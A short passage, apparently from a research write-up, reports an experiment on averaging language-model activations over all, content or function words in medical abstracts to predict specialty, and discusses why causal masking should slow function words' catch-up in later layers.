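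Vallisa and colleagues tested how the choice of words affects pooling. They averaged activations over all words, only content words or only function words in 928 medical abstracts, and used each average to predict which of 15 specialties the abstract belongs to. Content words gave good predictions from the earliest layers. Function words gave much worse predictions at first, but improved steeply around layer 19 and nearly caught up. So averaging over all words in early layers adds many vectors that contain little information about the topic, whereas in late layers most words' vectors contain some.

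They ran this test only on the two models without a causal mask, because in English the noun usually follows its article or preposition. In "the kidney", no layer of a causal model can add anything about kidneys to the activation at "the" unless the topic has already come up. Function words should therefore catch up less completely in causal models, particularly near the start of a text, so averaging over content words or later tokens may work better in those models.
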